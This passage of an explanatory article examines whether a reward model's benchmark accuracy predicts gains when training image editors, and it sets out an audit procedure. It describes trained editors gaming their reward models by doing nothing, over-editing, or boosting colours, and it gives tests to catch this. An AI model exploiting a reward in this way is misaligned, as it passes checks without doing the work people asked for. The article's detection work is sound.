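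Voters can also overlook the same things as the people whose choices trained the reward. For edits, these are often small changes to the background. While building its benchmark, *EditScore* found that experts working alone fully agreed on how to rank edits for consistency 83% of the time, while pairs of experts who discussed each image first agreed with other pairs 95% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to slight background distortions that one person easily misses. A casual voter who looks at two edits for a few seconds would presumably miss more of them.

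### Whether accuracy predicts a better editor

All of these checks come after an expensive training run. It would be cheaper to choose a reward model in advance by its accuracy on a benchmark of human choices. Long and colleagues report both accuracy and training results for four reward models, all of which trained the editor OmniGen2:

| Reward model | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench | GEdit before | GEdit after | Gain |
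|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore | 0.690 | 6.28 | 6.89 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.705 | 6.28 | 6.73 | +0.45 |
| EditReward | 0.792 | 6.42 | 7.19 | +0.77 |
| SpatialReward | 0.803 | 6.42 | 7.32 | +0.90 |

The two more accurate reward models produced the larger gains. But there are only four cases, and this pattern would appear by chance about one time in six.

The baselines also differ. The first two results come from *EditScore*. Long and colleagues ran the other two themselves and measured a higher starting score for the same editor, so the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table may partly reflect different set-ups. Within each half, accuracy predicted the order correctly once and incorrectly once.

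Even those orderings are uncertain. When *EditScore* compared two trained editors on GEdit by repeatedly resampling the test items, the 95% interval extended about 0.17 points either side of the difference. The final scores differ by 0.16 in the upper half of the table and 0.13 in the lower half, both smaller than that margin. The interval also doesn't include variation between repeated training runs.

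The gain and the accuracy in the EditScore row may not describe the same setup, because the gain comes from a version that averaged four scores for each edit, while the accuracy of 0.690 appears to come from a single score.

GPT-4.1 evaluated all four rows, was one of the rewards, and supplied EditScore's labels. This should have favoured the editor trained on GPT-4.1, yet that editor gained the least. The other gains may still come partly from changes that GPT-4.1 scores highly but people do not like. Long and colleagues reported severe content drift under EditReward despite its gain of 0.77.

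The rest of the training set-up can matter as much as the reward model. With the seven-billion-parameter EditScore as the reward, OmniGen2 reached 6.68 with Flow-GRPO and 7.21 with TempFlow-GRPO, a variant that gives the noisier denoising steps more weight. This 0.53 difference is larger than the range of gains in the table. Enlarging the group from 12 to 16 images, with fewer prompts per step to keep compute equal, lowered the score from 7.21 to 6.90. The starting editor also matters. Training with the reward model from *Joint Reward Modeling* raised the score of UniRef-Image-Edit, a stronger editor, only from 7.46 to 7.58.

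Accuracy is more informative about poor reward models. *EditScore* also trained OmniGen2 with general vision-language models as reward models, from the same starting score of 6.28. Training with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had an accuracy of 0.432, lowered the score to 6.22, while training with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had an accuracy of 0.621, raised it to 6.42. So a benchmark can probably help developers reject a bad reward model, but there is too little evidence to justify ranking good ones by a few points of accuracy.

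*EditScore* argues that the spread of a reward model's scores can matter more than the accuracy of its labels. It trained two reward models on the same edits, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and one with labels from GPT-5. GPT-5 is the more accurate judge, but the two reward models were almost equally accurate, at 0.637 and 0.638. The editor trained with the GPT-4.1-labeled reward model scored slightly higher, at 6.375 versus 6.292 with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator and 5.834 versus 5.768 with GPT-5. *EditScore* attributes this to the wider spread of scores produced by GPT-4.1's labels.

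There are two reasons for doubt. The algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, so a wider spread alone does not produce larger updates, though it might reduce ties. Also, a difference of 0.08 is about half the 0.17-point margin above.

### Test pairs that resemble a training group

Accuracy may predict so little because benchmark pairs differ from the pairs a reward model compares in training. The two benchmarks named EditReward-Bench both contain edits from a mixture of editors.

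| | EditReward-Bench from *EditScore* | EditReward-Bench from Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,072 pairs | 500 groups, about 1,500 comparisons |
| What people judged | Execution, consistency and overall quality | Instruction following and visual quality |
| Annotators | Two experts, who agree on a ranking | Three experts, working separately |
| Task for the judge | Choose the better of two edits | Rank two, three or four edits |
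| GPT-5's overall accuracy | 75.5% | 37.8% |

GPT-5's two results show why an accuracy figure means little unless we know which benchmark it comes from. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose edits with similar scores, and they count a set as correct only if the judge gets every comparison in it right. The accuracies given above beside the training gains, including EditReward's, all come from the *EditScore* version.

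When a benchmark pairs an edit from a weak 2023 model with one from a current commercial system, a judge can often choose correctly by general polish. In training, every edit in a group comes from the same editor, so that clue is largely missing. For example, the editor may paint the same car 12 times, with the results differing only in a few windows.

EditReward-Compass (May 2026) is closer to this situation, because many of its pairs come from repeated sampling of a single editor. It uses six editors for most tasks. For tasks that need world knowledge or complex reasoning, where open editors often fail, it uses ten, so some pairs still mix models.

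EditReward beat GPT-4.1 by 79% to 71% on the *EditScore* benchmark, but the order reversed on EditReward-Compass, where GPT-4.1 scored 66% and both EditReward and the EditScore model scored 56%. Yet GPT-4.1 produced the smallest training gain of the three reward models. Using more realistic pairs is a sensible improvement, but there is no sign in these three cases that it makes a benchmark better at predicting training results.

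EditReward-Compass also leaves out two kinds of cases that matter in training. It excludes the closest comparisons, because all five annotators must agree. It also takes its edits from released editors, so it includes none from an editor that has exploited the reward model under test for hundreds of training steps. A reward model that overrates added sunsets could do well on the benchmark because few of the test images contain one.

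### How to audit a trained editor

Developers can partly fill that gap by making the bad images themselves. The procedure below covers the reward model first, then the editor.

**1. The reward model should be tested before training.** The test uses about 50 photographs with instructions, a good edit of each, and the following test images, which are scored with exactly the formula that training will use.

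| Test image | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Untouched copy of the source | It scores higher than a weak but genuine attempt |
| Over-edited image, with the request carried out and the background changed | It scores as high as the good edit |
| Half-finished edit | It scores as high as the good edit |
| Good edit with stronger colours | It scores higher than the original good edit |
| Good edit shown with an unrelated source image | The consistency score does not fall |

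The half-finished edit is worth including because *EditScore* describes one that its own reward model overrated. The instruction was to remove a radiator and make a cat brown. The edit removed the radiator but left the cat with orange defects, and the model still gave it 22 out of 25.

**2. Choose the evaluation in advance.** Pick instructions that training will not use, including short ones, difficult ones and ones with several parts. Use one set to select the best checkpoint and a separate set to report the result.

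**3. Comparison with the base editor.** This check runs each checkpoint and the base editor on the same photographs, instructions and starting noise. It records execution, consistency and visual quality separately for each kind of task.

**4. The images can also be measured directly.** Useful measurements include the number of outputs nearly identical to the input, average saturation and brightness, and the amount of change outside the edited area. A rise in near-identical outputs may mean the editor is learning to do nothing, while more change outside the edited area may mean it is over-editing.

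**5. The evaluation should use at least two judges.** Neither should share a base model or a source of labels with the reward model. Each judge should compare every pair in both orders. If the judges disagree, the evaluator should look at the images instead of averaging the verdicts.

**6. People can compare the edits without knowing which model made each one.** Raters see the source image and both edits, and judge execution, consistency and visual quality separately. They check consistency in pairs. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 7 percentage points. The comparisons should include a random sample of high-scoring edits, since a successful exploit is most likely to be among them.

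**7. Response to new exploits.** If people find a new exploit, the next step is to return to a checkpoint from before it became common and add examples of it to the test images in step 1. Training can resume once the reward model scores those examples below the good edits.
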